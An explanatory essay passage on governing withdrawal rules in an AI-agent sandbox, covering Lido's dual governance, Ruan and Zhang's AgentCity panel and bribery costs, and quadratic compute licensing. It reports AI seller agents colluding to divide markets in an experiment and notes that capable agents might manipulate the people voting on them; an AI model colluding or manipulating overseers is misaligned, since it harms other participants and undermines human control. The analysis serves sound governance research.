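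Other participants would see the locked balances and might decide to leave first. Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* advises holders to request a withdrawal directly if they want to be ahead of rage-quit tokens in the queue. That is sensible for each holder, but it would encourage a run in a sandbox short of reserves.

A safer veto for a sandbox would apply only to decisions that loosen the withdrawal rule, and would let people object without leaving. It would also have to count how many people object as well as the balances they hold.

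### Separation of powers among agents and people

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) objects that many agents now plan a task, carry it out and judge the result themselves. Anbang Ruan of the NetX Foundation, which is developing a blockchain for agents, would divide these functions among separate institutions, as governments separate lawmakers from courts. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) turns this into a more detailed design, in which agents vote on rules for particular tasks, software carries them out, and people settle disputes. People also set fees, minimum deposits and the thresholds for freezing accounts, which agents cannot change. The design does not focus on withdrawals, but a withdrawal rule would fit best among the rules that people set.

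Power over the rules therefore rests with a human Override Panel, which makes it the obvious target for lobbying. Ruan and Zhang require a quorum of at least five and recommend seven. They bar anyone with a connection to an agent in the dispute, and no member can be the sole approver of more than two similar decisions in a row. Members post deposits that they can lose for misconduct. The cost of bribing the panel is at least

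C = ⌈2q/3⌉ × s

Here q is the number of panel members, s is each member's deposit, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a $1 million task with a seven-member panel, each member deposits about $143,000. Bribing five of them would cost at least $714,000, or 71% of the task's value.

That may be enough to protect a single task but not a withdrawal rule. The five large deployers in the earlier example would gain $30 million from a looser rule, so they could easily afford $714,000. The deposits would have to match the value of the rule. They also deter only conduct that somebody detects and punishes, and most lobbying is legal persuasion.

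In votes among agents, each agent has one vote, so an owner with 500 agents has 500 votes if it can afford the deposits. Agents rank all the options, as voters do in EVE Online's reformed elections, and software looks for groups with suspiciously similar rankings. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that a group might escape detection indefinitely if it coordinates only on high-stakes votes. Competing deployers who cooperate only on withdrawals would be such a group.

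The design also includes an automatic limit on market share, which could reduce the leverage of the largest deployers. But by Ruan and Zhang's figures, the default setting would still let one producer win roughly 63% of the tasks in a market of 15 or more. Funding is another weakness, because at the default settings the treasury would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700. Ruan and Zhang would change the settings to restore the balance, but until then whoever covered the shortfall could gain influence.

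Ruan writes that the institutions remain open to capture through "persistent lobbying, information asymmetry, or collusion", and that the design has no validated response. He suggests comparing how an institution enforces its rules with what its mandate requires, which resembles Carpenter and Moss's test. Other institutions would make the comparison, but they get their powers from the same constitution. His full plan has more than 60 institutions and would allow them to cost up to 12% of the value of transactions in the widest market, which would give deployers a legitimate reason to complain.

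Ruan illustrates his design with an imagined cross-border payment. Ruan and Zhang plan a simulation in which 200 agents work for 200 rounds under four arrangements. Halfway through, they would add 15 hostile agents, five of which would vote as a bloc. Because the simulated judges follow fixed rules and nobody can persuade or bribe them, even a successful result would not show that a human panel could resist lobbying.

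The closest completed experiment tested whether agents obey rules, not who influences those rules. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) had pairs of AI sellers choose how much of several goods to produce. Without any rules, half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion, with the sellers dividing the market between them. Telling the agents in writing not to collude brought no reliable improvement. When the researchers published fixed penalties that software enforced, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. This supports pairing a ban on exemptions with automatic penalties, but the researchers wrote the penalties themselves and no seller could lobby to change them.

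### Licences that need broad support

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people an AI agent affects should decide how much computing power it may use. In each period, verified people contribute a special currency for or against letting the agent run. If support is broad enough, the agent receives a signed licence for a fixed amount of computing. The chip running the agent stops when the licence runs out, so nobody has to enforce the decision separately.

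The rule for adding up contributions favours numbers over wealth. If people on one side contribute c₁, c₂ and so on, the strength of that side is

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Five supporters who give 4 units each have a strength of (5 × √4)² = 100. One opponent who gives 36 has a strength of 36, so the supporters win although they gave only 20 units in total. The agent may run only if its supporters' strength reaches a quorum and exceeds the opponents' strength by a set margin. Chandra and colleagues intend the quorum to prevent capture by a narrow group.

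An operator could use the same formula for withdrawal rules, although the paper does not discuss this. If five deployers each spent $800,000 in favour of a higher cap, their combined strength would be 20 million. If 1,500 small participants each gave $10 to oppose it, their strength would be 22.5 million, and they could block it for a total of $15,000. This makes opposition much cheaper, but the 1,500 would still have to hear about the proposal and bother to contribute.

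The formula works only if each identity belongs to a separate person. A deployer that split its $800,000 evenly among 100 fake identities would raise its strength from 800,000 to 80 million. Chandra and colleagues assume that some outside system prevents this. A deployer could also pay real people to contribute in its favour, much as companies pay for votes on Curve.

Another weakness is that, in the model, the agent's deployer commits to the quorum and the margins before each period, so the governed party helps set the rule meant to restrain it. Chandra and colleagues also point out that whoever holds the key that signs the licences has the real authority. They do not solve the problem that a capable agent might manipulate the people who vote on it.

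Their results are mathematical proofs under stated assumptions, and nobody has built or tested the system. They consider it unsuitable for adversarial trading agents or irreversible harm, and withdrawals from a sandbox could involve both. Two of its features would still be useful. The system can require a wider margin of support to start an agent than to keep it running, so a small swing in opinion does not switch it on and off. No amount of support can raise the agent's allowance above a safety ceiling that outside experts certify. A sandbox could likewise let participants vote on its withdrawal cap, but only up to a ceiling that neither they nor the operator could raise.

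### When a rule has to change quickly

The main drawback of these protections is delay. A rule that takes 90 days, approval from two boards and a vote to loosen may take just as long to tighten, while a run can be over in hours.

At Lido, a fixed pause on withdrawals could end before LDO holders had approved a repair. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describes a committee in which three of six members could pause withdrawals once, for 11 days, before the power expired on 1 March 2026. Veto signalling can delay a decision for up to 45 days, and Lido warns in its technical documentation that a decision under dual governance may take longer than a fixed pause lasts.

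A sandbox could reduce the problem by making its withdrawal rule easier to tighten than to loosen. A few members of the withdrawal board could immediately impose a short freeze, which would expire unless the full board renewed it. Raising the cap would still require notice, published evidence and a chance for the advocate to object.

Large deployers could try to capture this emergency power too. In the earlier example of discounted credits, a deployer that was still investing gained $3.5 million when the operator tightened the rule for everyone, and $14 million when it also received an exemption. It might therefore lobby for a freeze and request an exemption, claiming that its services are essential. The ban on exemptions is most important in an emergency, when the operator has the least time to check such a claim. If some payments are essential, the operator should define them in advance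 by purpose, not by deployer.

An expiry date prevents a temporary freeze from becoming permanent, but participants then know when to leave, as they did under Malaysia's one-year ban. An operator could instead reopen in stages. If participants were waiting to withdraw $200 million, it could release $20 million a week for ten weeks, paying each participant the same fraction of their request each week. The fastest agents would then gain nothing by being first in the queue.
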